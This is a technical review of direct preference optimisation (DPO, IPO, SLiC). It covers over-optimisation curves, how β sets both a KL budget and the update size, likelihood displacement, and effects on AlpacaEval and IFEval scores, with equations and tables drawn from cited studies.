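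A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small drop in any one run is weak evidence. The finding is convincing because the same rise and fall appears across loss functions, model sizes and values of β.

Performance declined less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC. At the same β, IPO usually ended with a lower KL divergence, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops widening a pair's gap once the gap reaches 1. One plausible reason is that updates for other pairs can keep widening that gap, and only IPO's loss narrows it again.

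IPO seems to reduce the harm from a badly chosen β without reliably improving the best result from careful tuning. In *RePO* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues tuned both methods on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. IPO scored 4 to 8 points below DPO in three of four settings and 2 points above it in the fourth. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for each of several methods, and every alternative to DPO did about as well or worse.

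### What β controls

The Pythia team described its values of β as "KL budgets", and within the range it tested, a smaller β let the models move further from the reference model. This relation can reverse when β is very small. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four values of β at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, consistent with the usual reading of β, but the model hardly moved at β = 0.0005.

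The reason is that β also sets the size of each update. Write Δ for the gap in log-probability ratios before multiplication by β, so that u = βΔ. The push on Δ is then $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which equals β/2 at the start. Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls below some small tolerance τ, which stands for noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited training time. Solving for the gap at that point gives

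$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

His experiments suggest a τ of about 0.0006, which gives a predicted gap of 51 nats at β = 0.1, 275 at β = 0.01 and 424 at β = 0.002. At β = 0.001 the push is below the tolerance from the start, so the model does not change.

These numbers apply to plain gradient descent. The Pythia runs used an optimiser that rescales its updates, which hides part of the effect. The rise and fall in win rate does not depend on how β is interpreted, because the researchers measured the KL divergence directly and plotted win rates against it. But a developer who lowers β and sees no decline may only have slowed the training.

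### The refitted curve

The Pythia team refitted the coefficients of Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, to its win rates. The formula fitted better than a quadratic in the KL divergence and about as well as a quadratic in $d$. A quadratic in $d$ that starts from zero has the form $d\,(a - b\,d)$, which is the formula Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. The win rates therefore support a rise and fall in $d$ but don't show which formula describes DPO. The difference between the two formulas is largest far beyond the peak, where the best-of-n formula falls back to its starting level sooner.

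Two differences from the original setting make the fitted coefficients hard to interpret. First, the formula gives zero when $d$ is zero, but the reference model already wins some of its comparisons, so the curve can describe win rates near the start only if the reference model's own rate is subtracted first. Second, Gao and colleagues fitted each curve to optimisation against one fixed proxy. In DPO the implicit reward changes with every update and differs between runs, so a curve through runs with different values of β joins points that belong to different proxies. The curve is a useful summary of the rise and fall, but it is weak evidence that the underlying process is the same as in the original setting.

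### Why model size matters here

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst with all three losses. At the same settings, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model declined least. Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of the tuned model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out this difference.

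The results are consistent with each other because a DPO model is both the tuned model and the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, these were separate networks, and the size of the reward model had a clear effect. In DPO, replacing a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one also makes the reward model smaller and probably less accurate.

The Pythia study has some direct evidence that the 1-billion-parameter model learned a cruder implicit reward than the two larger models. The researchers took summaries that each model had written for held-out posts and measured how much summary length explained the variation in the log-probability ratio. Length explained far more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model. Its reward was closer to "longer is better", a rule that is easy to learn but fails for very long summaries.

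Reliance on length cannot be the whole explanation, because it was also stronger in runs that stayed close to the reference model, and those runs declined less. The experiment also cannot separate the small model's weakness as a reward model from its weakness at generating answers. One way to separate them would be to use a small DPO model's implicit reward to select among a large model's answers, and check whether quality falls as early as it does for the small model.

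### Checks on newer models

These results come from small, old Pythia models on the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries in place of human readers. The same researchers repeated part of the work with Gemma 2, a newer model with 2 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. DPO and SLiC again showed the same rise and fall.

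Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter check in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They returned to Reddit summaries and trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for two epochs. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and later compared the tuned models' summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants they tried reached their highest win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted these results too.

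People labelled the Pythia pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could have come from differences between human preferences and GPT-4's. Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their own experiment by using one gold model for both jobs, and quality still fell. The training pairs carried correct information about the true objective, but DPO generalised wrongly from them to other answers.

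Wu and colleagues found a rise and fall in larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, but they used their own method, RePO, instead of DPO. RePO needs no reference model. Its loss for a pair of answers is $\max(0,\,\gamma - M)$, where $M$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, so a pair has no further effect once its $M$ exceeds the cutoff $\gamma$. The researchers trained each model with six cutoffs from 0 to 1. As the cutoff increased, win rates rose and then fell on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with a judge model.

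This result extends the pattern to general instructions and to models that were already instruction-tuned. It is only indirect evidence about DPO, because the researchers varied γ, whereas the Pythia team varied β, and they fitted Gao and colleagues' curve against the average margin $M$ instead of the square root of the KL divergence. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The Pythia results suggest that the decline is milder in larger models, but three sizes of one old model family are not enough to show whether it would eventually disappear.

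### Over-optimisation or overfitting?

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, accept that DPO models get worse but object to calling this reward over-optimisation. They reserve that term for a failure of reinforcement learning in which the model, while exploring, produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on and receives scores that are too high. DPO learns only from the labels on a fixed set of pairs and never uses a reward model to score new answers. In their view, its problem is therefore overfitting to that set, which makes the model generalise less well to new prompts.

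They support the distinction with an experiment on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. A version trained with DPO beat the original in 66% of comparisons and beat a PPO version, which was severely over-optimised, in 62%. DPO clearly avoided PPO's collapse. But the experiment compared only finished models, so it cannot show whether the DPO model's performance peaked earlier in training.

A DPO model gives every possible answer a probability, and therefore an implicit reward, whether or not the answer appears in the data. Training fixes the rewards of the answers in the pairs only relative to one another, and many different reward functions fit the same pairs equally well. The model extrapolates the rewards of all other answers. In reinforcement learning, a reward model first overrates a bad answer, and the tuned model then has to learn to produce it. In DPO both happen at once, because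 overrating an answer relative to the alternatives means making it more likely.

The implicit reward also makes it possible to check DPO against the definition of over-optimisation, which requires the proxy to improve while the true objective falls. Implicit rewards leave out a constant for each prompt, but the constant cancels when one subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers from that of the tuned model's own answers:

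$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)\big] = \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so a DPO model's answers always outscore the reference model's by its own implicit reward, and the lead widens as the two models drift apart. A run in which the KL divergence rises while the win rate falls therefore meets the definition of over-optimisation. However, the rising proxy score is less informative here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their proxies stayed fixed, whereas DPO's implicit reward changes along with the model and could hardly have fallen.

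An appendix to the Pythia study describes the same failure token by token. In that account, the model's probabilities for the next token encode estimates $Q_i$ of the reward that each possible continuation will bring. The value of a partial answer combines all of them, including those for tokens that never followed it in the data:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_i e^{Q_i/\beta}$$

Suppose there are ten possible continuations, each worth 1, and the estimate for one of them is mistakenly 2. The mistake raises $V$ by 0.16 if β is 1 and by 0.77 if β is 0.1. A smaller β gives more weight to such overestimates, which agrees with the larger declines in loosely constrained runs.

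The evidence does not fit well with overfitting as the main cause of the decline. Overfitting should start the decline when the model sees the same pairs again, but the Pythia runs and Nguyen and colleagues' runs peaked well before the end of the first epoch. The model should also get worse at telling good answers from bad ones on held-out pairs, yet among Pythia models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relation to the win rate. Memorisation within a single pass is still possible when the same answers recur in several pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues saw with their reward model.

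Training on a fixed dataset does seem to worsen the decline. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024) in which quality fell even when the model kept writing new answers for labelling, but fell further when it trained on fixed pairs. Dai and colleagues themselves list a bias towards answers unlike the training data among DPO's known weaknesses. This is the same failure as in the implicit-reward account, so the disagreement is largely about which failures count as over-optimisation.

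## Why does DPO get worse when it trains for longer?

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers in each pair, so a model can lower the loss while moving probability to answers that nobody compared. The same network produces all the answers, so updates that widen the gap between two answers can also make the preferred one less likely. Longer training widens these gaps further, and quality falls if the lost probability goes to worse answers.

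### Many models fit the same comparisons

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates the problem with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. One annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers answer 2 to answer 1, and nobody looks at answer 3. The loss for the two contradictory labels is

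$$-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}$$

The loss is lowest at $u = 0$, which only requires answers 1 and 2 to be equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet that condition, and so do (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). The loss can therefore stay at its minimum as the probabilities approach (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives answer 3, which nobody judged.

The contradiction between the labels matters only because it gives DPO's loss a minimum that a model can reach. With a single label preferring answer 1, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's grows, but it still doesn't constrain the sum of the two probabilities. The next table uses β = 0.1 and a reference model that makes answer 1 twice as likely as answer 2.

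| Model | Answer 1 (preferred) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (never compared) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Tuned model X | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.62 |
| Tuned model Y | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Both tuned models make answer 1 ten times as likely as answer 2, so their losses are identical. In model Y, both answers have become less likely even though the gap between their log-probabilities has grown by 1.6 nats. This is called likelihood displacement.

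The same construction works for any dataset. Subtracting one constant from the log-probabilities of all the compared answers to a prompt, and giving the freed probability to other answers, leaves the loss unchanged. DPO's derivation leads to a single best model only if the comparisons cover everything the model could write, and in practice they cover a tiny fraction of it. The 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries contain at most 184,000 different texts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

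The loss alone does not determine which of these models training will reach. Suppose each answer had its own independent score, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score. A DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave answer 3's unchanged. If the scores start equal and the first two change by 2, the probabilities become 0.867 for the preferred answer, 0.016 for the rejected answer and 0.117 for answer 3, so the preferred answer gains from both of the others. Razin, Malladi and colleagues proved in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that the preferred answer never loses probability in a similar model, where answers are single tokens and the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. The preferred answer can lose probability when training changes parameters that several answers share.

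The Pythia team built a toy experiment with shared parameters. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible paths that stand for answers. The team first trained the network on three example paths, then on a single comparison between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with three values of β each. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often concentrating it on a few, and the two compared paths could lose much of their probability.

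Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noisy and differing results, which the researchers attribute to the loss having many solutions. They deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is in language models.

### How one update can lower both answers

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly when a DPO step makes both answers less likely. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

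$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and combines the learning rate, β and the pair's current weight in the loss. The gap grows by $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Invented values with $C = 0.1$ show the three possible outcomes.

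| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fall when their gradients overlap strongly and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient is often larger. This fall is common in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on both training pairs and held-out test pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows mathematically that, under mild conditions, standard DPO should lower the probability of all the compared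 answers.

### Why the problem grows with training

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, connect the fall to the length of training. They differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

When the preferred answer is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the DPO loss is 1,000 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's. As the rejected answer's probability, $\pi_l$, approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the preferred answer's probability vanishes, while the slope with respect to $\pi_l$ grows without limit. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting good answers and only suppresses bad ones.

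In a toy model of DPO, a three-layer network assigned probabilities to ten answers for each of four prompts. Four of the answers were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. Early in training, the preferred answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the preferred answers lost probability too, and it shifted to the two answers that were not in the data.

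The formula alone proves less than it appears to, because training does not adjust probabilities directly, and a fixed change in probability is a far larger relative change for an unlikely answer than for a likely one. The slopes of the loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are equal and opposite throughout training. Yan and colleagues likewise find, in an appendix, that the gradients for single tokens are of the same scale in both answers.

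The gradient condition gives a stronger reason for the late decline. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Training makes the preferred answer's tokens more likely and the rejected answer's tokens less likely, so $g_w$ tends to shrink and $g_l$ tends to grow. Pairs with overlapping gradients then move towards the case in the middle row of the table above, where both answers become less likely.

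Longer training also shifts influence to the pairs that the model still separates poorly, because DPO's weight on well-separated pairs shrinks. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) adds up each pair's weight over three epochs on 1,000 pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tenth of pairs with the most weight held 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, their share rose from 11% to 44%.

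Hard pairs probably include many that are mislabelled and many with nearly identical answers. Nearly identical answers tend to have overlapping gradients, so the late updates may come largely from the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Sasaki and Sato did not test this link.

### Where the lost probability goes

Earlier work had attributed displacement to small models, large datasets, long answers or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and chose which word counted as preferred. They repeated each run with ten different prompts and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability.

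| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
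| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, and similar ones occurred with IPO and in models without supervised fine-tuning. The size of a fall does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. In the largest, in Llama-3-8B, probability moved from "Yes" to the same word with different capitals or a leading space, while in the smaller fall from "Sure", some of it moved to the opposite answer.

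The cause is how a model scores its next token. The final layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal representation of the prompt. DPO moves that representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share.

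In the invented example below, the first coordinate of each vector measures agreement and the second measures emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement because "No" is the milder refusal. The table shows the effect of moving one unit in that direction, ignoring changes to the token vectors themselves.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
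|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The update does what the label asked, since "No" has gained on "Never". But "Yes" has gained much more.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. They add up the model's internal representations across the positions of each answer, which gives a vector $S_w$ for the preferred answer and $S_l$ for the rejected one, and compute

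$$\text{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. Its formula has the same structure as Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in the preferred response's probability, but uses internal representations instead of gradients.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard chat dataset, and trained three models on separate groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the further the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The score partly reflects length, since a longer rejected answer tends to raise it when almost all the representations have positive dot products with one another, as they do here.

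When the same team trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, displacement made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had written two answers per request, and refusals were labelled as preferable, but in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

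### Why step-by-step solutions are exposed

The preferred and rejected solutions to a mathematics problem often differ in only a few tokens. For example, the preferred solution might be "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 + 5 = 53" and the rejected one "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 + 5 = 51". Lowering the probability of the rejected solution can also lower the probability of tokens it shares with the preferred one, but the effect depends on where those tokens appear. The common explanation, that all the shared tokens become less likely, is therefore only partly right.

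Before the first difference, the two solutions have the same tokens in the same context. Those tokens add equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the gap, so DPO does not directly train the model on "4 × 12 =". Sasaki and Sato measured this kind of cancellation in chat data. In five models, more than 90% of the entries in a typical pair's DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4–20% in the corresponding gradient for supervised fine-tuning.

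After the two solutions first differ, they still share tokens, but in different contexts. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 after the correct 48 and 0.70 after the incorrect 46. DPO raises the plus sign's score in the first context in proportion to $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$ and lowers it in the second in proportion to $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the decrease outweighs the increase in both. The plus sign then becomes less likely after the correct 48 as well, even though it had nothing to do with which solution was labelled as better. A long solution has many such tokens, so small losses accumulate. A loss of 0.02 nats on each of 100 tokens cuts the probability of the whole solution by 86%.

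According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug* found that preferred answers lost probability during DPO when the two answers in each pair were only a few edits apart. Razin and colleagues accept that *Smaug* demonstrated this in controlled settings but found that the pattern does not generalise. When they ranked chat pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, the ranking did not predict which groups' preferred answers would lose probability, and the preferred answers in nearly every group gained. The two findings are compatible, since pairs of chat answers rarely have the near-identical wording of two worked solutions. A small edit distance is therefore a warning sign in mathematics, but edit distance is a poor general measure of risk.

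Mathematics is also vulnerable because most possible answers are wrong. A chat prompt has many acceptable replies, so probability that moves away from one can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is harmful when only a few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links displacement to the losses that several groups have measured on mathematics and reasoning tests. The argument is a little too strong, because a model can word a solution in many ways even when only one number is correct, and a shift from one correct wording to another does no harm.

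Experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest that the source of the solutions matters too. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions to competition problems, and GPT-4 graded the results. With pairs written by the 33-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's share of fully correct solutions rose from 32% to 37%. When the preferred solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from another model, the share fell to 27%.

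Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how likely the rejected solutions are at the start of training. Solutions that the model might have written itself start out likely, so they take longer to reach the very low probabilities at which suppression dominates. The rejected solutions' log-probabilities did fall most slowly in the first case. But the larger model improved from 44% to 47% with both kinds of pair, so the effect may depend on the model's ability.

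### Harmless and harmful falls

A model can improve even as the probability it gives to preferred answers falls. The Pythia team plotted win rates against the average fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred summaries. Win rates rose as the log-probability began to fall, and declined only after it had fallen by a certain amount. The team concludes that some fall is necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

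Their reason is that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so its own answers have roughly the same distribution as the preferred ones. With $\rho_\theta$ again standing for the tuned model's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log\rho_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

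The average therefore has to fall as soon as the model changes, whether its answers get better or worse. To give more probability to summaries better than those in the dataset, the model has to take it from other summaries, including the preferred ones.

This explains a modest fall averaged over many prompts, but not the collapse in one good answer's probability from 0.85 to 0.01. It also cannot be the whole cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues found displacement in models without the initial fine-tuning.

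Some drops in an answer's probability are corrections. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it when the answer wins fewer. If people choose an answer 70% of the time and the model predicts 86%, its probability should fall.

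When the preferred answer's probability falls, Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suggest that it is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved models. The training log normally tracks only the compared answers, so developers have to sample new answers and judge them to tell the two cases apart.

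A model can get worse even when the probability of the preferred answers holds steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on questions about company filings, with an extra term in the loss that kept the preferred answers' likelihood roughly constant. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts from a passage barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points.

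Neither the sorting task nor the extraction task appeared in the preference pairs, so the training log did not include their correct answers. The log-probability of those answers fell by 1.47 nats per token on sorting but by only 0.15 on extraction. Yuan ran no comparison without the extra term and does not settle the cause. The style of the data may be responsible, since most of the preferred answers were about 200 words long and the sorting task needs only a label.

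## What happens to instruction-following as preference tuning lengthens?

"Instruction-following" covers both judged chat quality, which AlpacaEval measures, and precise instruction-following, the ability to obey checkable constraints, which IFEval measures. Longer preference tuning can keep raising judged quality after precise instruction-following has begun to fall. The size of that fall, if any, depends heavily on the preference data.

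### AlpacaEval and IFEval during one run

The clearest case comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The researchers used PPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, against a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback pairs, which reflect GPT-4's preferences. Their standard recipe made one pass through about 61,000 prompts, but this run made three.

The AlpacaEval score rose throughout, but the IFEval score peaked after about 500 updates, halfway through the first pass, and then fell. Anyone looking only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that three or more passes were best.

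AlpacaEval probably kept rising because its judge is also GPT-4. This explanation fits the results of a sweep over the KL penalty, in which the weakest penalty gave the highest AlpacaEval score while other scores dropped.

The reward model carried some information about constraints. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model, IFEval rose from 43.4 to 51.0 and AlpacaEval from 5.0 to 22.4. IFEval declined only under heavier optimisation than this, which is consistent with over-optimisation if the reward kept rising, as it normally does in such runs. But there was only one PPO run, and an IFEval score at this level has a standard error of about two points on the benchmark's 541 prompts, so the position of the peak is approximate.

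A longer series of DPO measurements shows no such fall. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through eight rounds of DPO, generating new answers for each round. The model's IFEval score started at 72.6 and stayed between 71.5 and 72.6, a range of six prompts. The score never rose above its starting value either, so the rounds may have changed the model too little to reveal a decline.

### The Olmo 3 dataset-size sweep

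Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs in *Olmo 3* (2025). They chose the preferred answer in each pair by model size, ranking a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer above a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues had proposed the idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), arguing that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes.

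Scores on AlpacaEval and the logic test ZebraLogic rose until training used about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Beyond that, adding more pairs left the scores flat or lowered them. Scores on the mathematics test AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall. Early experiments with pairs labelled by a GPT judge showed similar trends.

Every run made a single pass through its data, so larger runs used new pairs instead of repeating old ones. The sweep therefore does not test repeated epochs, and memorising repeated pairs cannot explain the decline. The Pythia models also peaked within their first pass. New pairs of the same kind would normally help a model generalise. If they make it worse, the more likely causes are what the labels reward and how far the extra updates move the model.

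The published curves plot benchmark scores against the number of preference pairs and don't include the KL divergence or a proxy score. They show a turning point for judged chat quality, but they leave out IFEval, so they don't show whether precise instruction-following has one too.

AlpacaEval scores peaked in this sweep but not in the PPO run, possibly because of where the labels came from. Geng and colleagues found that the size rule agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 80.5% of the time on answers from two smaller Qwen models, so training hard on the rule can move a model away from the answers AlpacaEval's GPT judge prefers.

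Olmo 3's AlpacaEval scores also include the correction for length, which can turn a rise in win rate into a fall. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reports such a case, in which a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model went through several rounds of preference tuning on new answers. In the last rounds, its answers grew much longer and its length-corrected win rate dropped below that of earlier rounds.

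### Scores before and after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues also published scores for four models from before and after the DPO stage. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 77.9 → 75.9 | 30.0 → 28.3 | 43.9 → 50.6 |
| 32B Think | 83.9 → 80.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
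| 7B Instruct | 81.7 → 82.0 | 27.4 → 29.3 | 21.8 → 43.3 |
| 32B Instruct | 87.7 → 87.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |

Judged chat quality rose by 7 to 28 points in all four models. Precise instruction-following fell slightly in both Think models. In the Instruct models, IFEval scores barely changed and IFBench scores improved.

The individual losses are small. An IFEval score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Another table in the same report gives the 32B Think scores as 83.7 and 82.3, a fall of 1.4 points instead of 3.3. The main evidence for a real loss in the Think models is that the results agree across two benchmarks and two model sizes.

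Several differences between the two recipes could explain why only the Think models got worse. The Think pairs all came from the size rule, whereas the Instruct data also included GPT-judged pairs. The Instruct team also filtered its chat pairs so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The length of the Think models' reasoning did not directly cause the decline, because the evaluation removed the reasoning before checking the constraints.

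Other before-and-after comparisons found little or no loss. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), DPO raised the share of IFEval prompts answered correctly from 52.7% to 54.9%, averaged over four training runs. Five other preference-based methods ended between 53.5% and 54.3%. *CapTrack* (2026) tested a wider range of abilities and found an average loss of about 2.5% after DPO, against up to 12.7% after fine-tuning on example answers. It attributes the smaller loss to the DPO algorithm, but the DPO runs also used one-fifth of the learning rate.

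### The same model with different preference data

The most informative Olmo 3 result comes from tuning the same 7-billion-parameter development model on several preference datasets.

| Preference data | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Older pairs, made for OLMo 2 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-judged pairs from newer models | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with some weak models added | 81.9 | 44.4 |
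| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Size-based pairs only | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Size-based and GPT-judged pairs | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Training on size-based pairs alone almost doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered IFEval by 4.6 points, or about 25 prompts. Adding GPT-judged pairs brought IFEval back almost to its starting level and raised AlpacaEval further. A model can therefore improve greatly in judged quality with little loss of precision. All five newer datasets left IFEval a little below its starting point, and only the older one, which had the smallest effect on AlpacaEval, raised it.

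The difference probably comes from how the labels are chosen. A GPT judge is given the prompt and can mark an answer down for breaking a word limit. The size rule labels the larger model's answer as preferred even when only the smaller model's answer keeps to the limit. About 16% of the prompts in the final Instruct dataset come from sets built around checkable constraints, so precise instruction-following was one of the team's aims. The fall under size-based labels suggests a mismatch between the proxy and that aim.

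The comparison between datasets does not show a turning point in instruction-following, because each dataset has only one IFEval score after training. The datasets may also have changed the model by different amounts.

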